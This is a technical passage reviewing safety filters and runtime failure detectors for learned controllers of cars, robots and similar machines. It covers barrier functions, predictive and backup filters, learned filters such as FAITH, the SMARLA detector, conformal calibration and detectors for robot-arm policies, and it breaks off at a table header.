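Control engineers use safety filters to guard learned controllers for systems that move continuously, such as cars, aircraft and robot arms. They describe these systems with differential equations, and the actions are forces or steering angles that can take any value in a range. The learned policy still chooses the actions, and the filter passes the safe ones and alters the others as little as safety allows. The policy has no guarantee of its own. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic".

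Projection follows most directly from this aim. For continuous actions, the filter usually measures distance with the Euclidean norm, so it minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat a - \pi(s) \rVert^2$ over the safe actions $\hat a$. The safety constraint is the difficult part because it must exclude actions whose unsafe consequences appear only seconds later, and an optimiser must still be able to handle it many times a second.

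### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h$ of the state is positive inside the set that the system must not leave, zero on the edge and negative outside. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ never decreases at the edge ($\dot h \ge 0$ wherever $h = 0$). A filter based on this rule alone would do nothing until the system reached the edge.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built real-time controllers on a version that applies throughout the set. In the form given by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, it requires

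$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the edge $h$ may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, the fastest permitted fall is $\dot h = -\kappa h$. Its solution, $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, never reaches zero.

Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign. That version would require $h$ to keep growing everywhere inside the set, so the system could never approach the edge.

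To turn the condition into a constraint on the action, engineers assume a control-affine system,

$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a,$$

in which $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and $g$ how the action pushes it. The dynamics may be as nonlinear in the state as they like, but the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, the barrier condition becomes

$$\nabla h(s)^\top f(s) + \nabla h(s)^\top g(s)\,a \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s)).$$

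The state is known at run time, so everything here except $a$ is a fixed number or vector. The constraint is linear in $a$ and the distance is quadratic, so the projection is a quadratic program. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably, and every local minimum is also global.

A function qualifies as a barrier function only if every state has an available action that satisfies the condition. The distance $d$ to the wall, an obvious candidate for $h$, fails this test for the cart from the first section, which rolls at 6 m/s towards a wall 10 m away and can brake at up to 2 m/s². The derivative of $d$ is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would restrict the speed, which no action can change instantly. One solution is to include the second derivative, which gives what Ames and colleagues call an exponential barrier function.

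Another is to build the barrier from an evading manoeuvre. The engineer picks a manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h(s)$ as the smallest distance to the hazard that the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For the cart this gives

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v}{2}\,a,$$

so the condition with $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ is $a \le 2\kappa h / v - 2$. Full braking always satisfies it, even at the edge. At the start $h$ is 1 m, and the choice of $\kappa$ decides how hard the cart must brake. The last column assumes that the cart holds the action for 0.5 s, as in the original example.

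| $\kappa$ (per second) | Mildest braking allowed (m/s²) | $h$ after 0.5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −1.33 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.44 |

In the last row, the cart crashes even though the filter followed the rule. This happens because the theorem assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but the cart receives a new command only twice a second. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) avoids this problem by using a discrete-time version of the rule, $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the cart, $\gamma = 1$ reproduces the check in the first section, which allowed −1.30 m/s², and $\gamma = 0.5$ requires −1.64 m/s². However, the acceleration appears squared in this constraint, so the projection is no longer a quadratic program.

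Chauhan and Garg object that barrier filters are myopic, because a filter can satisfy the barrier condition at every step and still steer the system into a state where no action satisfies it. A valid barrier function rules this out by definition. But valid functions are hard to find for machines with limited brakes or motors, so engineers often use others, such as distance to an obstacle, and the objection holds for those.

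### One constraint, one formula

With a single linear constraint and no other limits on the action, the filter does not even need an optimiser. Write the constraint as $p^\top a \le b$. If the policy's action $a$ violates it, the nearest permitted action lies straight back along $p$, at the point where the excess $p^\top a - b$ has just vanished:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = a - \max\left\{0,\ \frac{p^\top a - b}{p^\top p}\right\} p.$$

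If the action already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. The barrier condition fits this form once both sides change sign. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, keep to one constraint even with several obstacles, by merging their barriers into

$$\tilde h = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\beta h_j}.$$

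This value is never larger than the smallest of the $M$ barriers and at most $\log(M)/\beta$ below it, so the merged set's only error is that it is slightly too small.

The formula needs $p$ and $b$, which normally come from a model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned them from data instead. They consider quantities with a limit, such as a temperature in a data centre, and call them safety signals. For a signal $c$ with limit $C$, a small network takes the state and outputs a vector $p(s)$ that predicts how the action will change the signal one step later:

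$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + p(s_t)^\top a_t.$$

The prediction is linear in the action, even though the network may be nonlinear in the state, so setting $b = C - c(s_t)$ gives the correction directly. Dalal and colleagues call this a safety layer because it sits on top of the policy network like another layer. They say it takes three lines of code to implement.

Suppose the temperature is 0.8, the limit is 1, and the policy sets two heat sources to $(1, 1)$. If the network outputs $p = (0.3, 0.4)$, the predicted temperature is 1.5, an excess of 0.5. Dividing the excess by $p^\top p = 0.25$ gives 2, so the layer subtracts $2p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and executes $(0.4, 0.2)$. The predicted temperature is then exactly 1. The second source is reduced more because it has more effect on the temperature.

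When there are several signals, the layer computes a correction for each and applies only the one with the largest multiplier. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for an agent avoiding walls, because usually only one wall is closest, and they saw no problems near corners. For signals that interact more closely, they suggest learning one joint signal, but they tried this only in a rudimentary way.

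The experiments used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it steers a spaceship between walls by firing its engines. For each task, a network with ten hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, was enough. Agents with the safety layer never violated a constraint while learning in any of the ten runs per task. Penalties in the reward did not prevent all violations at any of the six settings tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because without it the episodes kept ending at a wall.

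Prediction error can be a misleading way to judge such a model. Varied training data mattered more than accurate prediction. When each training episode repeated a single random action, the network predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well.

The layer checks only one step ahead. With distance as its signal, it would allow the cart's +1 m/s² acceleration, as the one-step monitor in the first section did. By the time it intervened, each further metre of clearance would take 8 m/s² of extra braking. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by tightening the limits. They kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9 on a segment from 0 to 1, and the spaceship 0.05 from walls 1 apart. That was enough for these tasks, but the method gives no way to work out how much margin a heavier or faster machine needs. An engineer who knows the stopping distance could use it as the signal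 instead of distance, but this would bring back part of the model that the method was meant to avoid.

### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive filter replaces the barrier function with a plan. It accepts an action only if it can find a sequence of later actions that leads the system safely into a terminal set $M$, where a known controller can keep it forever. For a car, $M$ might contain the states in which it stands still at the roadside. With a horizon of $L$ steps and a model $F$, the filter solves

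$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \lVert a_0 - \pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_0 = s,\ \ s_{l+1} = F(s_l, a_l),\ \ s_l \in S_s,\ \ a_l \in A,\ \ s_L \in M.$$

The filter executes only $a_0$ and plans again at the next step. It keeps the rest of the plan as a backup in case the next problem has no solution or the optimiser fails to find one in time. The filter then continues with the old plan, which still ends in $M$. As long as the model is right, a first successful plan therefore protects the system indefinitely.

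Two early papers use this idea differently. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) applies the policy's action if a plan exists and otherwise follows the last plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also optimises the first action, as in the formula above, so it is a projection method.

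The horizon limits how much freedom the policy keeps. If the terminal set $M$ contains the states in which the cart stands still before the wall, the cart needs six steps of full braking to reach $M$. A filter that plans five steps ahead finds no plan, although the cart can still stop. With six steps it accepts only full braking, and with seven it can accept a milder action. A larger terminal set would also give the policy more freedom, but the engineer has to know one. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles can make the terminal set change over time, and they know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when it does.

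Planning also takes computing time. In Chauhan and Garg's simulations of three systems, a predictive controller that solved a problem of this kind averaged between 2.8 and 9.3 milliseconds per step. That is fast enough for a loop that runs 60 times a second, which allows 16.67 milliseconds per step, but these were small systems with at most three spatial dimensions. They also trained a network to imitate the corrections that such planning produces. The network took about 5 microseconds and had similar safety rates, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

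### Handing over to a backup controller

A safety filter does not need to optimise over all possible plans if one trusted manoeuvre is always available. The simplex architecture, from which shielding developed, is based on this principle. Dalal and colleagues describe the same arrangement as common in industrial systems, in which a conservative backup takes over when the high-performance controller comes too close to a limit and keeps control until the system is well away from its limits again. The backup is usually inefficient, so every unnecessary takeover costs money.

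How often that happens depends on the test that triggers the switch. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three modern tests. All three need a backup policy that can bring the system into a terminal set within a fixed time and then keep it there. The recoverable set is the surrounding region from which the policy can do this.

- **Backup barrier functions** treat the recoverable set as the safe set. The filter simulates the backup from the current state, derives barrier constraints from points along that path and solves a quadratic program. It never executes the backup itself, only the nearest action to the policy's that satisfies the constraints. This makes it a form of projection.
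- **Model predictive shielding** simulates the policy for one control interval and the backup after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the policy keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the backup acts.
- **Gatekeeper** runs the same simulation for many switching times, up to a horizon of several seconds, and picks the latest switch that works. The policy keeps control if any switching time greater than zero passes.

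The last two are forms of replacement. Both apply full braking to the cart, because driving longer towards a fixed wall never makes the backup controller's task easier. Gatekeeper does better when delaying the switch to the backup controller helps, for example when an obstacle is about to move out of the way.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided gatekeeper's search includes switching to the backup controller after one interval. The proof is short because that is the only switching time model predictive shielding checks. They prove nearly the same result for backup barrier functions, but it may not hold for states on the boundary of the region where the barrier filter stays inactive.

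They also ran two driving simulations. In the first, a robot must travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup is to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives in a clear lane, and its backup is to change to an empty lane on the far side of an occupied one. The table gives averages over five trials. The times in brackets are for a version of gatekeeper that tests all switching times in parallel.

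| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: policy unchanged (% of time) | 28.8 | 55.3 | 87.5 |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: computing time (ms) | 10.33 | 1.31 | 10.86 (1.30) |
| Highway: policy unchanged (% of time) | 60.8 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Highway: computing time (ms) | 27.90 | 2.64 | 3.63 (2.97) |

With the first two filters, the robot in the hallway retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got through. On the highway, the same filters forced an unnecessary lane change. They assessed the policy by whether the backup was still possible, and they switched to the backup because the occupied lane was about to block it.

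These scenarios suit gatekeeper, and Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop it. Gatekeeper has a further drawback that the percentages do not show. Model predictive shielding always keeps a verified escape open from the current state, whereas gatekeeper may let the policy drive through a stretch with no escape because it predicts that one will exist later. On the highway these certified stretches averaged six seconds. If the other vehicle brakes or swerves during that time, the certificate no longer holds and there may be no backup to use. Kim and colleagues list prediction accuracy as a limitation of all three methods, but it matters more the longer a filter relies on a prediction.

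### When the model is slightly wrong

Projection leaves no margin for an error in the model, as the example of the worn brakes in the first section showed. Even a smaller error can cause a collision. If the brakes decelerate the cart at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs 7.54 m to stop after the projected action but has only 7.16 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. Immediate full braking would have stopped it in 9.47 m, within the original 10 m.

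With $\gamma = 0.5$, a barrier function filter does not go straight to the edge, but this only postpones the problem if the policy keeps asking for acceleration. The first action is −1.64, which leaves 7.21 m. The cart needs 7.06 m to stop, so it is still safe. However, each step may use up half of the remaining margin, and after the third step the cart has 2.93 m left and needs 2.95 m to stop.

Theoretical results also address this problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays in a relaxed, slightly larger version of the safe set. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues adds that the barrier condition drives the system back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. Both results are useful when the edge of the set lies some way before the hazard, as with a lane marking. They don't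 help the cart, because its relaxed set extends into the wall, and outside the original set the condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

Predictive filters have a similar weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail by putting the system in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and following it leads the system back to states where the original filter works, although the system may violate the constraints on the way.

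The most dependable remedy is still to include the error in the model beforehand, as with the worn brakes. Krasowski and colleagues describe the general version, in which a bounded disturbance term covers everything the model leaves out and data can tighten the bound. The guarantee then holds only if the actual disturbance stays within that bound.

### Unwanted resting points

A filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. For example, a robot that can set its velocity directly may be heading straight for a goal with a round obstacle centred on its path. When the robot reaches the obstacle's edge, the barrier condition forbids any velocity into the circle. The policy's chosen velocity points straight at the centre, so the nearest permitted velocity is zero, and the robot stays there.

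The robot can also stall when it starts near that line, which matters more because it will rarely be exactly on it. With equal pull in both directions, a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. But if the controller corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls the robot back towards the line. The resting point is then "asymptotically stable", meaning that nearby states end up there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) states the general finding in its title. Backup filters can stall in a related way, as with the robot that kept hiding in the hallway.

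Chen and colleagues try to remove such points by adjusting the controller and the filter together. They simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting states at a time and penalise its distance from the goal, along the way and at the end. The optimisation changes the controller's gains, the slope of $\alpha$ and the weights that define "nearest" in the projection. The barrier condition stays in force throughout, and extra constraints ensure that every intermediate controller would reach the goal without the filter.

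In a disc-shaped safe area, the original design had two unwanted resting points, one of them attracting, but none appeared after training. With a single obstacle, training turned one attracting point into a repelling one. No linear controller with such a filter can remove this point entirely, because paths that pass the obstacle on the left and on the right have to separate somewhere. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three attracting points and one repelling point. The points that remained after training were all repelling, and every sampled path reached the goal.

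These simulations involve a point moving in a plane under a linear controller, which is a much simpler system than a robot driven by a deep network. The remedy also changes the controller, so an engineer cannot use it with a finished policy from a supplier. The practical option then is to search for stalls in simulation and adjust only the filter.

### When the smallest change is not the best one

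*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to minimal-change filters. The smallest change that makes the current action safe may not give the best return over the whole task. Finding that change can be slow when a robot has dozens of joints and the safety condition is a neural network. If no safe action exists, the projection has no solution, so the filter provides no way to limit the damage.

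FAITH replaces the optimiser with three trained networks. The first is a safety critic, which estimates the consequences of an action for safety. Let $H(s)$ measure harm, with positive values for violations. The critic approximates the worst harm the system will meet after action $a$ if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Bigl\{H(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s', a')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An action counts as safe if $Q \le 0$. A second network, the backup actor, learns to propose the action that minimises $Q$, since searching all actions during training would take too long. The third network is the filter. It takes the state and the policy's action $a$ and outputs a corrected action $\hat a$, and its training minimises

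$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q(s,\hat a) + \delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ grows to a large value. When safe actions exist, this approximates projection. When none exists, the second term is positive for every action, and a large $\lambda$ makes the filter prefer the least harmful one. In an ideal filter, the harm of the chosen action exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. The reason is simple: the filter would accept more harm only to save distance, and it can save at most $D^2$.

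To address the first objection, Zhang and colleagues train the policy with the filter already in place. The policy receives only the task reward and learns to plan around the corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for this approach. Training through a filter loses none of the return that a safe policy could achieve, provided the filter always keeps the system in states from which safety is possible and never alters an action that would have done so anyway. An exact projection can meet these conditions, so the objection applies mainly to filters added after training.

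In a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, FAITH had no violations and an average return of 19.2. When the policy was not trained through the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and the safety rate to 98.4%. In a simpler task, moving a point along a line, the optimal solution is known. FAITH again had no violations when safety was possible, and its return of −220.6 was close to the best achievable, −219.4. A policy trained through an exact barrier function matched that best return to one decimal place. A learned filter therefore offers little benefit when engineers can write down a valid barrier function.

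For the second objection, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions. The search was 18 times slower, and its safety rate in the driving task was 96.9% instead of 100%.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The baseline was a barrier filter that treats the robot as a single moving point and corrects only its walking command. The table shows a cautious setting of that filter ($\alpha = 0$) and a more permissive one ($\alpha = 1$) over 4,096 episodes.

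| | Walking: safe (%) | Walking: return | After a push: safe (%) | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37 | 2,428 | 21.53 | 123 |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95 | 2,094 | 84.52 | 116 |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71 | 2,362 | 78.56 | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95 | 2,365 | 85.45 | 80 |

In walking, FAITH matched the safety of the cautious setting and the return of the permissive one. Its safety advantage over the permissive setting was only about ten episodes in 4,096, so the simple barrier did well for a model that ignores the robot's limbs. The barrier was also at a disadvantage because the policy had been trained without it.

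The push test concerns the third objection, because a hard enough push leaves no safe action. FAITH learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area, which explains its low return. In the episodes that every method failed, FAITH intruded into the area by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barrier filters, but these differences were smaller than the spread between episodes. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated recovery from a light push and a fall away from the protected boxes after a strong one on a physical Unitree G1 robot, but they collected no safety statistics.

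FAITH lacks the safety guarantee that motivated safety filters, because its critic is an estimate. Its safety also depends on tuning. In the task with the moving point, halving the maximum $\lambda$ hardly changed the safety rate, but cutting it to a quarter of its original value reduced the rate from 100% to 0.01%.

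## Learned detectors that predict a violation

A learned detector estimates from the controller's behaviour how likely the current run is to end in a violation, and raises an alarm if the estimate is too high. It does not need the environment model that a shield requires, or the permission to change actions that a safety filter requires. Some learned models also correct the action. A pure detector leaves the response to a person or another system, so its warning has to come early.

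Zolfagharian and colleagues argue for such monitors from the position of an engineer who did not build the controller. Models of the environment are hard to develop and validate, and the engineer usually has no access to the network's internals or its training data. Testing the controller, however, produces runs that contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. Zolfagharian and colleagues also object to shields because they force the controller away from its policy, whereas an early alarm lets engineers choose the response.

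### From Q-values to an alarm

Zolfagharian and colleagues' detector, SMARLA, uses only the controller's Q-values, which makes it black-box in their broad sense of the term. It works for controllers that learned by Q-learning, have a finite set of actions, and always take the same action in the same state.

To collect training data, engineers run the controller from random starting states and label each episode as safe or unsafe. The episodes contain far too many distinct states for a simple classifier (about 425,000 in one test case), so SMARLA groups them. It divides each Q-value by a chosen bucket width $d$ and rounds the result up, which gives a bucket number:

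$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil.$$

Two states belong to the same abstract state if their bucket numbers agree for every action.

Suppose there are two actions and $d = 0.2$. Q-values of (1.31, 0.95) and (1.38, 0.83) both give the bucket numbers (7, 5), so the two states count as one abstract state. Q-values of (1.42, 0.95) give (8, 5), which is a different abstract state. The reasoning is that a controller treats two states alike if it expects about the same reward from every action in both.

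Each episode then becomes a row with one entry per abstract state, which is 1 if the episode has visited that state so far and 0 otherwise. A random forest learns from these rows which combinations of visited states tend to come before a violation. It consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the episodes. While the controller runs, SMARLA updates the row at every step and uses the average of the trees' predictions as the probability of a violation. Each prediction takes a few milliseconds.

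The trees do not all agree, and SMARLA turns their disagreement into an interval around the average $\bar p(t)$:

$$\bar p(t) \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions at step $t$ and $m$ is the number of trees. This allows three alarm rules:

- **Upper bound:** raise the alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50%.
- **Average:** raise it when $\bar p(t)$ itself reaches 50%.
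- **Lower bound:** wait until the bottom of the interval reaches 50%.

The upper-bound rule should warn earliest and raise the most false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose it to err on the side of caution.

This design discards a lot of information. The row does not record the order of the states, so approaching a hazard and backing away from it can look the same. If the controller wrongly values a dangerous state as highly as a safe one, both may fall into the same bucket, and the forest can then distinguish them only by the rest of the episode. The bucket width also needs tuning for each controller, because Q-values depend on the scale of the reward. The best widths in the three test cases were 0.11, 5 and 0.2.

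### Three test cases

In the first test case, Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole, and a violation occurs if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out on the right, and must not cross the left border. In the highway task, a car drives fast on three lanes and must not collide with other vehicles. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a separate detector for each task on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. They let the episodes continue after an alarm to see whether a violation followed.

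| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Violations caught (upper bound) | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms (upper bound) | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| False alarms (average) | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| False alarms (lower bound) | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Average step of the alarm (upper bound) | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Steps left: average | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| Steps left: minimum | 67 | 57 | 1 |

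In the two simpler tasks, SMARLA predicted every violation dozens of steps ahead. The highway results are much weaker. The detector missed 19 of 59 collisions, and its warnings came an average of three steps before the crash. That is still 45% of the episode, close to the "halfway" in the summary of the results, but a driver who has to take over depends on the actual time left before the crash.

The poor highway results may come from the features. The buckets reduced about 116,000 states to only 136 abstract ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore tried counting how often an episode visited each abstract state instead of recording only whether it had. This improved accuracy late in the episode, but false alarms under the upper-bound rule rose from 46 to 67.

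### When fewer than half the alarms are real

The highway detector raised a false alarm in only 46 of 941 safe episodes, or 4.9%. That rate sounds low, but safe episodes were 16 times as common as unsafe ones. Both the 40 caught collisions and the 46 false alarms refer to the upper-bound rule, so the share of alarms that were real is

$$\frac{40}{40+46} \approx 46.5\%.$$

Someone who responds to these alarms would be wrong more often than right. The corresponding shares are 90% for Cart-Pole and 98.5% for Mountain-Car.

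Yet the published precision for the highway task, from step 10 on, is 96.3%. This is a weighted figure. It averages the accuracy of the "unsafe" verdicts and the accuracy of the "safe" verdicts, and weights each by how common that class of episode is. The episode counts give 895 correct verdicts among the 914 episodes without an alarm, so the weighted precision is

$$0.941 \cdot \frac{895}{914} + 0.059 \cdot \frac{40}{86} \approx 94.9\%.$$

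The easy verdicts on safe episodes account for nearly all of it. The remaining gap to 96.3% probably arises because the published figure is based on the verdict at a single time step and seems to use the average rule, whereas the episode counts include any alarm during the run. Step 10 is also late for this task. In the episodes that SMARLA caught, the collision came after about seven steps on average, so many of those runs had ended before step 10.

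Weighted recall has the same weakness, because it is the share of all episodes that the monitor classifies correctly. Calculated from the counts, it is 93.5%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1%.

When violations are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. The test controllers violated their specifications in 6% to 13% of episodes, which is far too often for deployment. If a better driving controller crashed in one run out of 1,000, and the detector still caught 68% of crashes and raised false alarms in 4.9% of safe runs, only about one alarm in 73 would be real. At that violation rate, even the excellent Mountain-Car detector would raise about two false alarms for every real one. This may be acceptable if the response is mild, such as easing off the accelerator 73 times to prevent one crash, but 73 emergency stops on a highway could cause other crashes.

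### What the spread across trees measures

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often violations happen. For example, about 70% of the episodes to which it assigns 70% should end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret their interval similarly, writing that the actual probability has a 97.5% chance of lying below the upper bound, but the formula does not support this.

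The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval extends 5.9 percentage points to each side of the average with 100 trees, and 0.6 with 10,000. The interval measures how precisely the forest has computed its own average. Extra trees improve that precision but add no information about the highway, because they learn from the same episodes. If those episodes contain no crash of a certain kind, all the trees will underestimate its probability, and the interval will be narrow but wrong.

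The same caution applies to other ensembles. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compare detectors for reinforcement learning in *OOD-RL-Bench* and note that disagreement within an ensemble is not by itself a calibrated probability. In practice, the upper-bound rule lowers the alarm threshold slightly, by an amount that depends on the number of trees. It can still be useful, but an engineer has to measure its error rates on new episodes.

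### Setting the threshold on successful runs

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit. It works with any detector that produces a score. The engineer collects $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the detector and notes the highest score in each. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, with

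$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and $\alpha = 0.05$. This gives $k = 19$, so the threshold is the highest score among the 19 runs. If a new successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold could guarantee that this chance is at most 5%.

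The limit applies to a whole run of any length because the calculation uses each run's maximum. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this version simple but conservative. Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so many detectors use a threshold that varies with time. At each step, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin calibrated in a similar way.

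The added 1 in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula again selects the highest maximum. Without the added 1, the 95th percentile might be the 19th of the 20 maxima, which a new successful run would exceed with a probability of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses such an uncorrected quantile, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

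Even with the correct formula, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 runs per set, about 14% of sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%. More calibration runs reduce this variation.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists common changes that break this condition, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, different operators and changed surroundings. Although conformal calibration needs no model of the environment, such changes can invalidate the limit, and the engineer then has to recalibrate.

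This calibration does not limit missed violations, because it uses no failed runs. For example, a detector that gave each run a random score could be calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. To limit missed violations too, an engineer would need a set of failed runs that is exchangeable with future failures. Failed runs are rare for a good controller, and the next failure may be of a new kind.

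The limit also doesn't determine what share of alarms are real. If one run in 1,000 fails and the detector raises false alarms in 5% of the others, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one, even if it catches every failure.

### Detectors for robot policies

Much of the recent work on runtime detection monitors robot-arm policies, most of which learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Many are vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies have no Q-values, so SMARLA cannot monitor them. Several detectors instead use the network's internal activations, so they do not treat the policy as a black box.

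This work also uses "failure" differently, usually to mean that the robot did not complete its task. A robot that leaves a carrot beside the bowl has failed even though it harmed no one, and a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the bowl may still count as successful.

A run's outcome does not show when it went wrong. SAFE, an earlier detector, labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing runs. They train a small recurrent network to score how suspicious each step is, so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. A second training term finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

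The detector's balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, was 83.4% for OpenVLA and 89.2% for π0 on tasks it had not trained on in the LIBERO-10 simulation benchmark. The better version of SAFE scored 77.5% and 80.1%, and guessing would score 50%. On a real robot arm with π0.5, the detector scored 91.4% and 97.2% on new tasks in two sets. It took a millisecond per step, while a vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate. However, the detector's accuracy scores are averages over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs, and most operators would find that too many.

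*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trains a detector on signals that need no labels, such as whether the robot's successive plans contradict each other and how large its movements are. People then mark the moment of failure in only 15% of the training runs, which the detector selects because its predictions for them are least certain. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, where 0.5 is chance. For individual time steps on new tasks, FailureSpot reached 0.905 with π0, compared with 0.766 for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA it reached 0.665, slightly below SAFE's 0.677.

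The meaning of the label-free signals depended on the policy. For π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that tends to fail by swinging its arm about, they gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 on new tasks. For π0 they gave 0.31 to 0.42, which is worse than chance, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and its plans are then very consistent. Detectors that rely on consistency alone have difficulty with such failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines a consistency check with a separate check on whether the task is progressing, and its method needs no failed runs for training.

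*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses task progress as its only signal. It fits a linear function that estimates, from π0.5's activations, what share of the task remains. The labels need no manual annotation, because the share remaining at step $t$ of a successful demonstration of length $T$ is $1 - t/T$. At run time, the detector compares the estimate with the share that would remain in a demonstration of average length, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind.

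This takes 0.026 milliseconds per step. In simulation, it achieved an AUROC of 0.909 for whole episodes, close to SAFE's 0.930, although SAFE trained on failures as well as successes. The next table shows the share of failures that each detector had caught by a given point in the episode, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned for these tasks.

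| Failures caught (%) | After 25% of the episode | After 50% | After 75% | At the end |
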